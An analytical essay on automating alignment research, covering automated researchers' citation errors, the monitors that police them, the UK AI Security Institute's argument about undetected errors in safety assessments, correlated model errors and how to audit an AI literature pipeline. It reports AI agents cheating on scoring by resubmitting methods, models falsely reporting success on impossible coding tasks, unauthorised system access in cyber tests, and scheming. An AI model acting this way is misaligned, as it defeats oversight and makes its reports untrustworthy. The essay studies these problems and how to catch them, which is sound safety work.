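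It is also unclear how much of the convergence came from the survey. All five AARs ran on the same model, read the same forum and could recall the same well-known papers. The run without a survey could help separate these causes, but Chen and colleagues report only its score.

If the goal is only to raise a benchmark score, converging on one method seems mostly a good use of evidence. It would be a bigger fault in a project meant to find out which approaches work, because 200 variants of one method give little information about the alternatives. The variants may also share a weakness that none of the benchmarks measures.

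### A chimeric reference in an AAR's mini-paper

The paper includes the mini-paper for the AARs' best method against deception. The mini-paper's first reference is "Chua & Evans (2025), Behavioural Consistency Training", with an arXiv identifier that belongs to a different paper, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*.

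The best human mini-paper on deception appears beside the AAR's and cites the same work correctly. This allows a comparison field by field:

| Field | AAR's reference | Actual paper | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chua and Evans | Chua, Rees, Batra, Bowman, Michael, Perez and Turpin | Chua et al. |
| Year | 2025 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Title or method | Behavioural Consistency Training | Bias-Augmented Consistency Training, with the rest of the title | Bias-augmented consistency training |
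| Identifier | Correct for the actual paper | – | Correct |
| Description | Trains answers under pressure to match the model's own unbiased answers | – | Much the same |

The AAR's description is accurate. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to reason the same way whether or not a prompt contained a misleading hint, such as a user suggesting the wrong answer. This reduced biased reasoning from that kind of hint by 86% on new tasks. The identifier is also correct, but the AAR gave the wrong title and year and listed an author who didn't contribute to the paper.

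This is a mild case of a chimeric reference, which mixes real and false details. İlter counted some similar references as real works with altered details. The identifier leads to the right paper, but a search for the title and authors probably doesn't. The formula in İlter's January audit gives the false title a similarity score of only about 29 out of 100 against the real one, so a title comparison would flag it.

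The paper calls its method BCT, which could also stand for "Behavioural Consistency Training". The AAR may have remembered the abbreviation and expanded it wrongly, although this wouldn't explain Evans.

The identifiers for at least three of the other six references in the mini-paper match the study's own bibliography. The other AAR mini-paper in the publication, on sycophancy, is harder to check because it cites five works by author and year alone. It cites "Bowman et al. (2022)" to support training general dispositions instead of behaviour on specific tasks. The only 2022 work by Bowman in the study's bibliography is about measuring progress on scalable oversight, which seems a poor match, but without a title readers can't tell whether the AAR meant that paper.

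The one wrong reference in the deception mini-paper isn't enough to estimate an error rate, particularly as Chen and colleagues chose to print that mini-paper for its benchmark score. The 1,601 mini-papers have at least five references each, or at least 8,005 in total. About 11 of these would be fabricated at İlter's rate of 0.14%, while more than 1,100 would be wrong at the deception mini-paper's rate of one in seven.

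The pair of mini-papers is also poor evidence that humans cite more accurately than AARs. The humans could use AI tools to search for papers and write up their ideas. A second expert then reviewed each submission, assessed how well the cited work supported it, and could request corrections. The AARs' mini-papers had no comparable review.

### Checking a survey entry against its sources

The paper also includes one abridged survey entry, on catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns a new task. An AAR working on sycophancy added the entry during the run, so it provides little evidence of the librarians' accuracy.

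The AAR recommends on-policy distillation. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each piece of text. On-policy means that the student trains on answers it has just generated instead of a fixed set of examples. The AAR proposes a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher.

Both arXiv identifiers lead to the intended papers, and the shortened titles are recognisable. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compares forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Its first author is a different Chen from the lead author of the AAR study. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a model acts as its own teacher, with the teacher shown a worked example that the student can't see.

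The entry's claims fit these papers less well:

| In the entry | *Retaining by Doing* | Shenfeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both works show that on-policy distillation, with a teacher close to the original model, reduces forgetting | Supports on-policy training, but didn't test this kind of distillation | Supports the claim |
| Drifting far from the original model causes forgetting | Found a moderate correlation, with exceptions | Make a similar claim, citing *Retaining by Doing* |
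| Reverse KL forgets less than forward KL in multi-task settings | Found this in one simulation and the opposite in another | Got the best performance from forward KL |
| The teacher should be a frozen copy of the original model | Didn't test it | Found it stable but consistently worse than a teacher that slowly follows the student |
| The method suits a model with about 2 billion parameters | Found benefits from on-policy training at 1 to 1.5 billion | Found that their method did worse than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion |

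KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log [*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)].

The result depends on the order of *P* and *Q*. In forward KL, *P* is the target and *Q* is the student, so the student is penalised heavily for missing answers that the target gives. Reverse KL swaps them and penalises the student for giving answers that are unlikely under the target.

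*Retaining by Doing* compares forward and reverse KL in a simulation that represents old knowledge and a new task as separate peaks in a distribution. Reverse KL preserved the old peak better when the simulated model could also have two peaks, but lost slightly more of the old knowledge (0.70 against 0.64) when the model could have only one. The AAR's phrase "multi-task settings" may be a garbling of "multi-modal", which means having several peaks. The paper's experiments on real language models compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which differ in more than the direction of the KL.

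The claim about drift probably came from a human source. Shenfeld and colleagues write that models that stay close to the original forget much less, and cite *Retaining by Doing* among their evidence. But that paper found a correlation of only 0.52 between distance from the original model and forgetting. In one case, a small Llama model learning general knowledge questions drifted less when trained on its own answers than on a larger model's (39 against 48), but forgot more (34.6 points against 28.9). If the AAR relied on Shenfeld and colleagues, it repeated an overstatement already in the literature.

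The remark about model size matters most in practice because the AAR was working on a 2-billion-parameter model. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that small models learn too poorly from an example in the prompt to be good teachers. Their method beat supervised fine-tuning by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion. The printed entry leaves out this condition, just as the searcher in the earlier hypothetical example left out the size of the student model. The full entry may have included it.

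The AAR's recipe also differs from the published method in a way that could avoid the problem. Its teacher reads the same question without the pressure to agree, which probably requires less skill than learning from a worked example. A frozen teacher may also be reasonable when the aim is to preserve old abilities. The entry is a plausible proposal for an experiment, but it is an unreliable summary of the two papers in ways that a reference checker would not have detected.

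### What the monitors check

The system has three kinds of monitor, all of them language models:

- A code monitor reads the program before training. It rejects a method that uses benchmark data, learns from the AAR's own answers or those of another frontier model, or has a larger model generate its data.
- A second monitor compares the mini-paper with the code. It rejects the method if the two differ materially, or if the mini-paper omits a detail that someone would need to repeat the run.
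- A cheating monitor reads the record of each AAR's work after the run, including its reasoning. It looks for actions such as tampering with the scorer, inventing results or training on benchmark questions.

The cheating monitor and a follow-up review confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the AAR resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the team reported came from these 39 cases.

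None of the described checks covers references. The second monitor can establish that a mini-paper describes its own code accurately, but it doesn't open the works the mini-paper cites. The AARs have to cite at least five works, and a wrong reference can count towards that minimum. The rule may encourage errors, since Naser found that models gave no references until asked. However, the AARs can search the web, which should reduce the need to cite from memory.

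The system freezes each mini-paper before training and posts the same text with the results. This stops an AAR from inventing a better explanation for its method afterwards, but it also preserves any wrong reference. Other AARs can then read the mini-paper and copy the reference into their own.

### When a wrong reference matters

The evaluator tests the trained model and does not use the mini-paper, so the chimeric reference did not affect the method's result, which was to close 82% of the gap on deception. An AAR could also have gained from following the survey entry despite its faulty summary. The entry recommended much the same technique as self-distillation from a frozen copy of the model, which raised the best result in the restricted sycophancy runs to 18.7%. If the advice had been bad, the AAR would have lost about half an hour of training and received a low score.

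Testing against a benchmark only corrects errors that affect what the benchmark measures. In one test, an AAR team worked against a single prompt injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. False claims about forgetting are especially likely to go uncorrected because the capability check is coarse. An AAR could wrongly trust a method to prevent forgetting, and the resulting model could lose ten points on instruction-following and still pass.

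Parts of the study also depend on the literature, with no benchmark to correct errors. To measure how varied the AARs' ideas were, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into families that another agent had drawn from a literature review. If that review merged two different approaches, the ideas would look less varied than they were. AI judges rated novelty by searching for earlier work, so gaps in search coverage could inflate the ratings.

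References matter again when people take over the work, because Chen and colleagues intend the mini-papers to let humans understand and refine the methods. A researcher might check the related work section to see whether someone has already tried an idea on larger models. A wrong title could keep them from finding the answer, and a summary that leaves out model size could lead them to the wrong one.

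Errors in a survey would also do more harm if experiments were slower. With about 150 attempts in a run, an AAR team can try many bad leads and still have attempts left for better ones. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will only appear when a model works for days, and that studying them could require many long runs. A team that can run only three such experiments has to rely much more on the survey to choose them. On hard-to-supervise tasks, where no benchmark can show whether the answer is right, an error in the survey could carry through to the conclusion.

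## The UK AI Security Institute's argument about undetected errors

A benchmark score can show that a training method has failed, but no benchmark measures whether a whole body of research shows that an AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) argues that AI agents could therefore produce convincing but badly wrong evidence of safety, even if no agent intends harm. The four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

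### The argument premise by premise

The paper examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. Agents and human researchers study a new model together and decide whether it is safe enough to use. If they decide it is, the model joins the work on its successor, and people do less of the research with each generation. The plan works only if the first generation is safe.

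Each decision rests on an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that the new model is not scheming. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. It has to show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the models rated 95% likely to be safe are safe.

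Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming. They also leave aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next model, because people would then at least know they had failed. Their argument has four premises.

The first is that a safety assessment depends on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for a good answer, though people can do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as spotting a bus in a photograph. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the answer is also systematically flawed. Alignment has many such tasks because researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They study proxies instead, such as honesty tests, and must judge how far the results apply to the model in real use.

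The second premise is that these tasks lead to errors nobody detects. Some occur in single outputs, such as a paper that draws too strong a conclusion from an honesty test. An agent trained on flawed human feedback will tend to make the mistakes that its reviewers miss. Other errors occur in aggregation, when every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty but the assessment combines them wrongly. In the paper's example, an agent writes ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten conclusions can be wrong.

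Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests as evidence that agents make errors in single outputs. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But the developers caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

The third premise is that errors in AI research will be harder to find than errors in human research. The paper gives five reasons. For each, the last column of this table adds a possible example from a literature survey. These examples are not in the paper.

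| Reason | How it hides errors | Possible example in a survey |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones they miss | A readable summary that leaves out an awkward condition |
| Alien mistakes | Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers don't look for them | A correct identifier with an invented title |
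| More correlated research | Agents share weights, training data and training methods | Several surveys that miss the same forum post |
| Research volume | Assessments draw on more papers, with more hidden links between them | Hundreds of papers that rely on one flawed dataset |
| Arguments people can't evaluate | Solutions may use concepts that no human reviewer understands | A survey organised around such concepts |

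The fourth premise is that alignment can't rely on trial and error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. This error did little harm, but an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. One option is to train them on easier tasks, such as predicting the results of alignment experiments, and hope the skill carries over, but people can't tell whether it has if they can't judge performance on the harder task. Another is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Existing methods have no good way to recombine the parts when their errors are correlated.

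### Where literature errors enter

Bowkis and colleagues say little about literature tools, so what follows applies their argument to a case they don't develop.

A missed negative result can undermine an assessment in which everything else is correct. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a model is scheming. Five papers then report that a test found no sign of it. If each result is twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one, and their errors are independent, the probability of scheming falls from 50% to 3%. Suppose a forum post then shows that a scheming model is as likely to pass the test as a safe one. The five results provide no evidence either way, and the probability should go back to 50%. If the index doesn't include the post, the assessor will still report 3%, and a reviewer who checks all five references will find nothing wrong.

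Something similar has happened with evidence other than literature. In 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An agentic search of roughly 141,000 transcripts led Anthropic to three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Nothing in the first search indicated that anything was missing, and Anthropic found the transcripts only in August, while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

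An overgeneralised summary affects a different judgement, that of how relevant an experiment on one model is to the next, more capable one. If the summary leaves out the model's size, the person making that judgement will probably give the experiment too much weight.

Literature tools could also introduce errors through two of the methods the paper considers for reducing the amount of evidence. In one, an agent picks a few key papers for the assessment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people then have to trust the agent's choice. In the other, which they call compactification, an agent writes a few new papers that capture what a large collection has found. A second agent tries to predict the collection's conclusions from the new papers, and the first agent's score depends on how accurate those predictions are. This scoring would penalise omissions and distortions, but it would also reward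 the first agent for copying any mistake that the original papers share.

### Counting one finding several times

Survey readers often judge the strength of evidence by the number of supporting papers, which works only if the papers could have been wrong independently of one another.

Suppose *n* studies estimate the same quantity. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

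σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent studies would have variance σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of studies:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For 20 studies with a correlation of 0.3, this is 20 / 6.7, or about three.

| Correlation of errors | 5 studies | 10 studies | 20 studies | 100 studies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
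| 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Here ρ is the correlation between the studies' errors. Their results should agree anyway if they measure the same thing well. A correlation of 0.3 can be read as meaning that 30% of each study's error variance comes from something they all share, such as a flawed benchmark. Averaging reduces the other 70% but not the shared part, so the effective number of independent studies can never exceed 1/ρ.

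The idea is old. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit of 1/ρ for combining experts' forecasts.

The formula shows how much the ten papers in Bowkis and colleagues' example could mislead. Suppose the odds are again even at the start and each paper's result is twice as likely from a safe model. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming is 0.1%. With a correlation of 0.3, the ten papers count as only 2.7 independent ones. If their errors follow a normal distribution and their results are equally strong, the odds are 2^2.7 to 1, or about 6.5 to 1, and the probability of scheming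 is 13%. Someone who wrongly assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of more than 100.

Literature surveys can also contain exact repeats. Suppose a survey lists ten papers in support of a claim. One ran an experiment, five others quote its result, and the remaining four ran their own experiments, so there are five independent results. A plain average over the ten papers gives the repeated experiment 60% of the weight, which makes the average only as precise as 2.5 independent studies. Counting each experiment once raises that to five, the same gain in precision as doubling the number of independent experiments.

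Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between errors in alignment papers, so the figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. Real correlations also differ from pair to pair. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated, and that correlations can change suddenly. If models learned to interfere with their own training, for example, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same time.

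### How shared models and surveys raise the correlation

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had small models choose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. For two different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten different models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In a simulated market, 40 copies of one model were no more accurate than a single copy.

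Training on human preferences seems to be one cause of correlated errors. In a 70-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 68% to 78% but also raised the correlation of errors from 0.47 to 0.75. The questions may exaggerate the problem, since they target beliefs that all the models could have picked up from the same web pages. Some questions are also hard for everybody, which would make human errors correlate too. Begin and colleagues didn't test a human group, so their results don't show that AI errors are more correlated than human ones.

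Switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Pairs from the same company had more correlated errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that harder questions explain little of the trend.

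*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared faults, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster makes a large error in the same direction.

The same problem limits the use of AI reviewers to check AI research, because unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence when reviewers' errors are correlated than when they are independent. *RoPoLL* (2026) estimates that its panels of three AI judges are worth about 1.5 independent judges. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions.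 A correlation of 0.2 in the scores that determine their answers raises this to about once in 2,000, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about once in 70.

A shared literature survey could raise the correlation further. If 20 agents read a survey that wrongly says a test works on large models, all 20 may choose that test and make the same mistake, even if their experiments are different and carefully run. If the survey raised the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5, the effective number of studies would fall from 3.0 to 1.9. Anthropic's automated researchers shared both a model and a survey.

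A shared survey can also stop agents from repeating old mistakes, and one correction reaches all of them. Giving each agent a separate survey would make their errors less correlated only if the surveys had different gaps. Surveys that the same model wrote from the same index might have the same gaps.

### Replies to the argument

One objection is that human literature reviews contain errors too, as the misreported citations in medical journals show. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same kinds of error, but they claim that reviewers will find the errors in AI research harder to catch. The evidence for this claim is thin. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to test part of it by giving safety researchers faulty outputs without warning to see whether they notice. Its author never ran the test and now thinks the design mostly wouldn't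 work. Even a good comparison of AI and human reviewers would only show which are worse at judging a body of work, and both could be too unreliable for a decision about releasing a powerful model.

Another reply is that benchmarks can settle some questions without human judgement. Chen and colleagues make this point about their automated researchers in response to Bowkis and colleagues. It is convincing for questions such as whether a training method reduces sycophancy on a given test, but somebody still has to judge whether the test represents real use. Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Benchmark results alone therefore can't show that they cover every danger that matters.

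Experiments can also expose false claims in the literature, and would catch many errors long before a company released anything. The lack of safe trial and error is therefore a smaller problem for individual claims than for the final decision. Developers can also learn from current models' failures in use. Anthropic, for example, was able to study real misbehaviour in the four Claude incidents without a catastrophe. But there may be no such warnings with more capable models, and new experiments on the same proxies can't show whether the proxies are any good.

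Many literature errors, such as invented titles and unsupported citations, are also easy to check. This weakens the argument as it applies to errors in single outputs, because confirming a quotation is not a hard-to-supervise task. Part of the judgement about a body of work is easy to check too. The text usually makes clear whether a paper ran its own experiment or quotes someone else's, so a checker can find most repeated findings. Shared assumptions are harder to find, particularly if every paper in the field makes them, and checking the cited papers will not uncover a negative result that the survey missed.

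Assessors who know that some AI-written research is wrong, but can't tell which parts, could also give all of it less weight. This discount can be applied to judgements about a whole body of work, and it could prevent much of the overconfidence that Bowkis and colleagues fear. But a large amount of research would then change people's minds only a little. An assessment could be calibrated and still fail to show a low risk, in which case the plan would stall. The discount would also have to be large to make up for a strong correlation that nobody knew about.

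### Carlsmith's case for automation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic. In 2025 he argued that there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely, and that people should try very hard to do so because human researchers may be too slow to keep up with AI progress. His first goal is an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers. It would be far less capable than a superintelligence, so it should be easier to make safe, and it could then help with making a superintelligence safe.

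Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which researchers interpret experiments and test the predictions that follow. He calls a third kind conceptual research. It has neither experiments nor formal proofs to check it, so people can only think and argue about it, as in philosophy. He thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where human evaluation has a good record. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in fields such as biology.

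He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the evaluation of the rest. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, on how AI behaviour carries over to new tasks, and on what happens inside models. The results could show when to trust an AI's judgement on questions that people can't check directly.

For this to work, people need to evaluate the research well enough, especially the conceptual part. They also have to prevent scheming, or get sound work out of models that might be scheming. And they need enough data, computing power, staff and time, which probably means slowing the development of more capable AI. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly fail at any of these.

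Literature tools matter most to the evaluation requirement. Much of a survey of experiments is the kind of research that Carlsmith expects people to evaluate well, because others can repeat the experiments and compare the summaries with the papers. A conclusion about a new model based on all the experiments together is harder to check. Carlsmith describes a safety case as partly conceptual, because it combines varied evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that the first automated researchers won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test, and that people could therefore do most of the conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that human judgement is good enough for that work.

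Researchers could use finished work to test part of this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems solved after a model's training data ends, since the answers are known but the model can't have memorised them. An agent could survey the literature as it stood before a decisive experiment and estimate the result. Over many cases, its estimates would show whether it was overconfident, and whether it did worse when the earlier papers shared a mistake. The test would be less informative about questions that have no decisive experiment, such as whether a model more capable than its evaluators is scheming.

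## How to audit a literature pipeline

Suppose an AI pipeline writes a survey of 200 alignment works containing 1,000 claim-source pairs. Its main conclusion is that weak supervision (training a strong model on a weaker model's labels) recovers on average more than half of the performance gap, measured as in Anthropic's experiment. An auditor has a few weeks to decide whether to trust this conclusion. The survey and the audit's results are invented, but the tools' error rates come from published tests.

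The auditor needs the pipeline's search queries, the records it rejected and the notes its agents passed to each other. Without the notes, nobody can trace a faulty claim to the stage that introduced it. The auditor should also decide in advance what would count as a changed conclusion, which here is an average of 50% or less.

### Coverage

The auditor starts with a list of works that a good survey should contain. Researchers who haven't seen the survey can compile the list from course reading lists, human-written reviews and their own knowledge. The list should include forum posts, because the pipeline is likely to miss them, and negative results, because the survey's conclusion may depend on them.

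| | On the list | In the survey | Missed, but in the index | Not in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 25 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Forum posts and laboratory pages | 15 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

The survey contains 28 of the 40 works (70%), including 88% of the papers but only 40% of the posts and pages. Better queries could find the three missing works that are in the index, but the other nine require another source (see the last two columns). Because the list has only 15 posts and pages, the true share of such works that the survey covers could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. A longer list would narrow that range.

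A team of marine ecologists ran a test like this for *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*. Its search of Web of Science found 25 of 30 known articles. The query missed two, and three weren't in the database. Adding Scopus and Google Scholar brought the total to 29. But the team had refined its search terms until they found the listed articles, so 29 of 30 probably overstates how well the search found unlisted articles. An auditor should not show the list to whoever builds the pipeline.

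A tool's average recall in earlier tests can't replace this check. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* found that searching Embase, MEDLINE and Google Scholar together retrieved 96% of the relevant references across a set of reviews, but any single review still had a 33% chance of missing more than 5% of its relevant references.

The list shows what kinds of work are missing, but not how many works exist. Two separate searches can give an estimate. Suppose 120 of the survey's 200 works are about weak supervision and the rest are background. A person then searches for works on weak supervision without using the pipeline and finds 90, of which 60 are also in the survey. The second search has found half of the survey's 120 works. If it finds half of all relevant works, its 90 must be half of the total:

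estimated total = 120 × 90 / 60 = 180.

Together the two searches found 150 different works out of a total of about 180, which leaves about 30 that neither found. The survey is missing about 60 works, a third of the total.

Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease a register has missed. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version that works better for small numbers:

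estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found by each source and *m* is the number found by both. Here it gives 179.5, with a 95% interval of about 161 to 198. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applies capture-recapture to literature searches.

The interval allows for chance but not for similarity between the searches, which makes the estimate too low. Both searches will find famous papers more easily than obscure ones, so they overlap more than independent searches would. The same counts could come from a literature of 250 works:

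| | Works | In the survey | Found by the second search | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 100 | 90 | 60 | 54 |
| Obscure | 150 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 250 | 120 | 90 | 60 |

The searches are independent within each row, but the formula still gives 180, which is 70 works too few. The error would be larger if both searches used the same database, because neither could find a forum post outside it.

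The second search should therefore use a different route, such as following links between forum posts or asking researchers what they have read. The two searches can also be too different. If one finds mostly papers and the other mostly posts, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. Estimating papers and posts separately reduces both problems.

### Labels and rejected records

The most important label in a survey is "relevant", because a pipeline drops every record without it. Suppose the pipeline accepted 200 works and rejected 2,000 based on their titles and abstracts. Checking only the accepted works would reveal no wrong rejections, so the auditor reads a random 300 of the rejected records and finds three that belong in the survey. That 1% rate suggests about 20 wrong rejections among the 2,000, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 58.

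If the figure of 20 is right, a looser relevance rule would recover about a third of the 60 missing works. The others never reached the screening step.

Language models can screen records fairly well. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three older models on five medical and economic reviews. At the title and abstract stage, Llama 3.1 kept 90% to 100% of the eligible studies and reduced the human workload by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 saved more work but kept only 77% to 89% of the eligible studies. For comparison, a single person screening abstracts has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. Alignment research may be harder to screen because many forum posts have no abstract.

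Other labels need checking if the survey counts them. For example, if it reports that 100 of its 120 works on weak supervision favour the method, the auditor should read some of the 100 and some of the other 20, then correct the count with the formula used earlier for the conference census.

### Existence and identity of references

Looking up a reference takes little effort, so the auditor can check all 200 instead of a sample. Each check should compare the title, authors and identifier with the same record, because a chimeric reference can pass any one of these comparisons.

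Free software can do the first pass, but it creates work. If 2% of the references are fabricated, the survey has four fabrications and 196 genuine references. The last column applies the false-positive rates that Badalova and Mayr measured on three documents to those 196:

| Checker | Problems caught, of 33 | Valid references flagged, of 71 | Expected false alarms in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
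| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 77 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94 |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 99 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 146 |

The two-stage checker that Kim and colleagues built would raise only about seven false alarms at its measured rate, though that rate is probably optimistic. The first stage uses fixed rules to sort references into verified, hallucinated and uncertain. The second stage, a language model with search tools, checks only the uncertain ones. The team recommends treating a reference as suspicious if every database lacks it or its details conflict, and sending it to a person if only one database lacks it. Forum posts need an exception, because a genuine post may be missing from every database.

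Commercial checkers are harder to judge. *CiteAudit* (2026), which introduces another test for checkers, notes that most have no published methods or benchmark.

Published error rates may also be out of date by the time of the audit. When Kim and colleagues repeated their test of Claude Opus 4.7 after four months, its false-positive rate had risen from 7.2% to 15.4%. Rewording the prompt changed the rates of four models by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of valid references in the main test but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, after its training data ended. An alignment survey will contain many papers newer than the checker's training data.

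### A separate outcome for failed checks

A check can fail because a website blocks software, a page has disappeared or a database is down. The auditor should record these cases as "could not be checked", since counting them as errors produces false accusations and counting them as correct hides real faults.

Rao and colleagues' link checker marks a link as unknown if it can't tell whether the page exists. Between 10% and 20% of links were marked this way. When the team opened 600 of these unknown links in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. At that rate, if 40 of the survey's 200 links were unknown, calling them all broken would produce about 36 false alarms.

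### Support for claims

Checking whether a source supports a claim takes judgement, so the auditor checks a random sample of claim-source pairs. Suppose the source doesn't support the claim in 12 of 150 sampled pairs. The estimated error rate is 12 / 150 = 8%, or 80 of the full 1,000 pairs.

Another sample would give a slightly different number. A common way to calculate the 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

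(*p* + *z*² / 2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*² / *n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.08 and *n* = 150, the interval runs from about 4.6% to 13.5%, or from 46 to 135 unsupported pairs. If the auditor couldn't check six of the other 138 pairs, the observed rate itself would lie between 8% and 12%, depending on whether those six sources support their claims.

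An auditor who finds no errors in 300 random pairs still can't rule out an error rate near 1%. If 1% of pairs are unsupported, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* checks without an error is 3 / *n*. The limit is a little lower here because the sample covers 300 of the 1,000 pairs, but if eight pairs were unsupported, the sample would still miss all of them about 6% of the time.

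Eight errors could be harmless or disastrous, depending on which pairs they are in. Suppose the survey's conclusion depends on 40 of the 1,000 pairs, because they state the main experiments' results or the conditions under which those results hold. A random sample of 150 would include only about six of them. The auditor should check all 40, which means about 34 more checks.

The auditor should not average these extra checks directly with the random sample, because if the central pairs have more errors than the rest, the whole survey would look worse than it is. The auditor can report the 40 extra checks separately and estimate the overall error rate from the random sample alone.

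For each pair, the auditor should read the text around the supporting passage and list the conditions on the result, since a short extract may leave them out.

### Planted errors and blind checks

The 8% figure counts only the errors that the checkers noticed. To estimate how many they miss, someone else can add pairs with known errors to the sample. If the checkers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their recall is about 80%. Assuming no false alarms, the corrected error rate is 8% / 0.8 = 10%. With only 20 planted errors, recall could be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which would put the corrected rate between about 8.7% and 13.7%, even before accounting for sampling error in the 8% figure. The sample should also include known correct pairs, to measure false alarms.

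The planted errors should resemble those the survey is likely to contain. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, hid 20 faulty references among 100 from student dissertations. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all ten that cited nonexistent works, and Gemini Flash 3.5 caught nine, missing one whose title resembled a real paper's. The models detected only some of the other ten, which mixed real and false details. An audit that planted only invented titles would therefore overestimate how well its checkers work. Even catching all ten is compatible with a true recall as low as 69%.

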